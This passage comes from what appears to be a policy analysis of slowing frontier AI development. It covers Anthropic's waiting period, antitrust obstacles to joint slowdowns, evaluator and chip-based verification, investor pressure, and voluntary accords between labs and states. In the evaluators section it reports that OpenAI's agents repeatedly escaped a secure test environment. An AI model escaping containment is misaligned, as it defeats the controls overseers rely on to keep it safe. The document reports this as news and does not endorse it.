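The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, since it would set capabilities work back by only a week if a new model doubled the speed of research. Because the wait applies only to capabilities research, safety researchers could also start using a new model two weeks before the colleagues who build its successor. That may shift a little of AI's help from capabilities work to safety work, which delaying the model for everyone would not do.

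Investors did not punish any of this. Anthropic's shares, which had opened about 7% higher on the news, closed up 15.9%.

The delay weakens the argument Anthropic gave in February. The company had said it could not promise to hold back unless others did, and nine months later it held back alone. Anthropic could fairly reply that choosing to wait six weeks is much easier than promising to wait as long as safety requires. But the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it decides, and rivals and the public can't plan around it. Amodei hopes to formalise the November steps over time. On December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, the July version was still current.

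## Whether rival labs and governments can hold to a slowdown

Anthropic can end its six-week delay at any time, so its rivals have little reason to slow down in return. A joint slowdown would have to be legal, and each lab would need a way to check that the others were keeping to it. Investors would have to accept it, and a government would probably have to enforce it. A slowdown longer than the American lead over China would also need China's agreement.

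### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, whatever the companies' motives. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes several ways labs could cooperate. They could test each other's models, tell each other about accidents, pool compute for safety work, or agree to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. Joint testing doesn't deprive customers of anything, though labs that shared details of unreleased models might use those details to coordinate their commercial plans. A slowdown needs a riskier kind of agreement, like the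 pause, which keeps better products off the market much as a cartel limits output to raise prices.

Six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when Amodei called for slower development and leaders of the other three publicly supported him. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to labs asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears that AI could kill everyone, but thinks private agreements between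 powerful companies would cause that.

The suit has obvious weaknesses. The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and courts generally want more than evidence that rivals said similar things. Musk and Hassabis endorsed an essay without committing their companies to anything. The subscribers would also struggle to show harm from a slowdown while models are improving faster than before. But a signed agreement to delay new models would supply much of the missing evidence, so even if the suit fails, it may discourage labs from signing one.

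Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the US government need not take part in talks between labs but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without an exemption or new legislation. Both may be right, because they were talking about different things. OpenAI can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but it may need permission to agree with Anthropic on how long both will wait before using a new model.

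### Exemption, guidance or law

Congress had considered an antitrust exemption before Amodei asked for one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) discussed a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Protection for sharing security information would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down.

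AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

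The two requests are compatible, since an exemption could cover the years before Congress passes a law. But critics have reason to prefer the law, because under an exemption the companies would choose the limit, and they might choose one that hurts newcomers most.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the law should do about labs that agree to slow down. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan companies have described to it. The FTC can issue similar opinions.

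One expert doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Labs that defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would make a similar argument.

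Agency guidance is easier to get and to correct than a statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that antitrust agencies are already rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. An article on Lawfare suggests that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that Congress could create an exemption like the one companies already have for sharing information about cyberattacks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs already have more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver.

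But in a business review letter, the Justice Department only tells companies what it intends to do. The letter doesn't stop subscribers from suing. The safest legal route to a limit on speed is therefore a law that sets the limit, because labs that obey a law don't need to agree with each other. Amodei moved in that direction with his November proposals.

### What evaluators can confirm

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace. They can readily check facts that leave records inside a lab, such as when researchers first used a new model or how much compute a training run took. In late September, for instance, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. An evaluator with access to the company's computing logs could tell rivals whether training had stopped and when it resumed.

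Other facts are harder to establish. Evaluators could miss a project that a lab deliberately hid from them. They would also have to decide whether a new model was "significantly" more capable than the last, and people can disagree about that even with complete data. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to one full-time person for about every 2,000 employees. That was enough to study the company's rate of progress, but it would be a small team for policing daily use of its models.

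Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, so rivals and the public have to trust METR's judgement about the most important questions instead of checking the evidence themselves.

Labs could agree in advance on a few facts that evaluators would always report and no lab could redact, such as whether a lab had kept to the waiting period and what share of its compute went to capability research. The evaluators would withhold details that might help a competitor. Reporting so little would also reduce the antitrust risk, because the labs would learn almost nothing about each other's products.

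The reports would have to come quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took twelve weeks from start to publication, so a breach in the first week might have stayed secret for almost that long. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that cheated could gain much of a typical lead in that time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, honest pacing can break down when rivals take too long to notice cheating. A continuous log that triggers an alert would suit a slowdown better than a long assessment every few months.

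### Monitoring chips between states

Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's evaluators free access to its best laboratories. Chips are easier to monitor than research because they are physical objects, few companies can make the advanced ones, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity and cooling.

Inspectors could begin with manufacturers' records to find out how many chips exist, then use satellite images to help find the large data centres. These images can reveal a very large site, but can't confirm that it keeps to a limit. In Epoch AI's outside study of Huawei's Horinger site, for example, the highest estimate of the site's capacity was almost four times the lowest. To check that a site keeps to a limit, inspectors would have to visit, count the chips and install meters that record how much power they use.

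Finding out what the chips are doing is even harder. Chips could save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and inspectors could rerun a small part of the training to see whether it produced the same result. Each country would worry about inspectors learning its methods or stealing its models, so the checking equipment would need to be secure against both sides.

Monitoring need not be perfect if hidden chips can't achieve much. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, and a country has hidden 15,000. Training on those would take 20 months. If better training methods halved the compute required, it would take 10. Inspectors would therefore have to find a larger share of the chips as methods improved, or the countries in the agreement would have to limit research on those methods too.

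The rules two countries could adopt also depend on what inspectors can see. A waiting period before a new model helps with research suits American labs with evaluators inside. It is almost useless between rival states, because a data centre running a model for researchers looks much the same from outside as one running it for customers. A cap on research compute, which Lifland and Tadepalli favour, is also hard to verify unless inspectors can tell what the chips are computing. The total number of chips is easiest to verify, but capping it would also restrict ordinary use of AI.

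### What investors reward

A lab that slows down still has to pay for the chips it has ordered and keep its investors. Karpf points out that before its share sale, Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy, and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Such expectations would be hard to justify with today's models alone.

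AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's first essay. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the market's reaction gives labs a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they believe they should. He adds that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output next year, so a serious slowdown would affect far more than the labs. That also gives politicians a reason to oppose one.

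The timing suggests that talk of a slowdown contributed to the September fall, but one week of trading can't prove it. The fall also doesn't show what investors thought of Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither had yet sold shares to the public. It may better reflect what investors thought of the labs' suppliers. If labs trained fewer large models, chip makers would be among the first to lose sales.

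The larger fall in November appears to have had other causes. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. None of these worries was about labs pacing their research, though the last concerned political limits on growth. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its own delay.

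These movements may mean that investors fear lower spending across the industry but don't mind a short delay at one company that looks more trustworthy as a result. They could also be due to chance. A year-long delay would be a much better test than a six-week one.

Cash reserves can also let a lab slow down for a while. If Anthropic went back to losing money at its 2025 rate of $42 billion a year, the $81 billion from its share sale would last about 23 months. Labs could also keep selling existing models throughout a slowdown. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is allowed to weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, though this legal form does not require restraint. OpenAI has avoided some of the pressure for now by postponing its share sale.

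A rule that binds every lab would help most, because customers could not leave for a rival's stronger model if no rival was allowed to build one yet. The rule would not protect chip makers or the owners of half-built data centres, who would still have reason to lobby against it.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, these cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Some of the audits are external. Amodei writes that the accord also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

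Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord places no legal obligation on the companies. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast a lab may develop stronger models. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The agreement covers safety practices but does not slow the race between labs. Its audits could still catch a fault before a model reaches the public, and they would get companies used to outside scrutiny, which any later limit on speed would need. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. That outcome is not assured, because Trump had earlier dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

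Large labs could give the accord some legal force themselves by writing its audits into their published safety policies, which California requires them to follow. They would then have to carry out the audits, at least until they changed the policies.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2026 order that set up a federal review of the most capable models before release. Like the accord, the review is voluntary.

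On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

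The Paris Call includes governments that the White House Accord lacks, but fewer of the leading labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Neither document limits how fast the labs can develop AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress on talking about AI than on limiting it. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology. Amodei welcomed the hotline, citing the American fact sheet on the visit. Within days, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

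Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

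The hotline is therefore the most concrete result of the two meetings. It could matter a good deal in a crisis. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers without anyone's orders, the United States could say so before China took it for an act of war. But neither side can learn from a hotline how fast the other is advancing.

The Cold War suggests that rivals can agree to limits, but that reaching agreement can take years. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting missiles in 1972. Nine years would be far too slow if Amodei is right about the next year or two. Missile limits were also easier to verify than limits on chips would be, because satellites could count missile silos much more reliably than they can count chips inside a building.

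### What a workable agreement would need

Several of the necessary parts exist, mostly in voluntary form.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Some room for joint safety work, and a review of the antitrust guidelines | Protection from private lawsuits over a joint limit on speed |
| A common limit | Anthropic's own 14-day wait, and proposals for longer waits or caps on compute | A limit that any two labs have agreed to share |
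| Verification within the United States | Evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's promise to admit them | Access at every frontier lab, and findings that a lab can't redact |
| Verification between states | Satellite estimates of large data centres | Inspections and reliable records of what chips are doing |
| Enforcement | California's requirement that labs follow their own policies | Power to stop a lab that breaks a limit on speed |
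| China's participation | A hotline and a dialogue | Any written limit on development |

An agreement would also have to specify when labs could speed up again. If the condition for doing so were too vague, each lab could claim to have met it. A fixed end date would be clearer, but safety researchers might not have finished their work by then.

Labs and regulators could fill some of the gaps without Congress. The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, admit the same evaluators on the same terms and publish a common set of findings. Enforcement is harder because the rewards for cheating may be enormous. If a lab could gain $20 billion by secretly breaking a limit, had an 80% chance of being caught and kept the gain even when caught, the fine would have to exceed $25 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per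 violation. A regulator with the power to block a model's release and internal use would not need such a large fine, because it could take away most of what the lab had hoped to gain.
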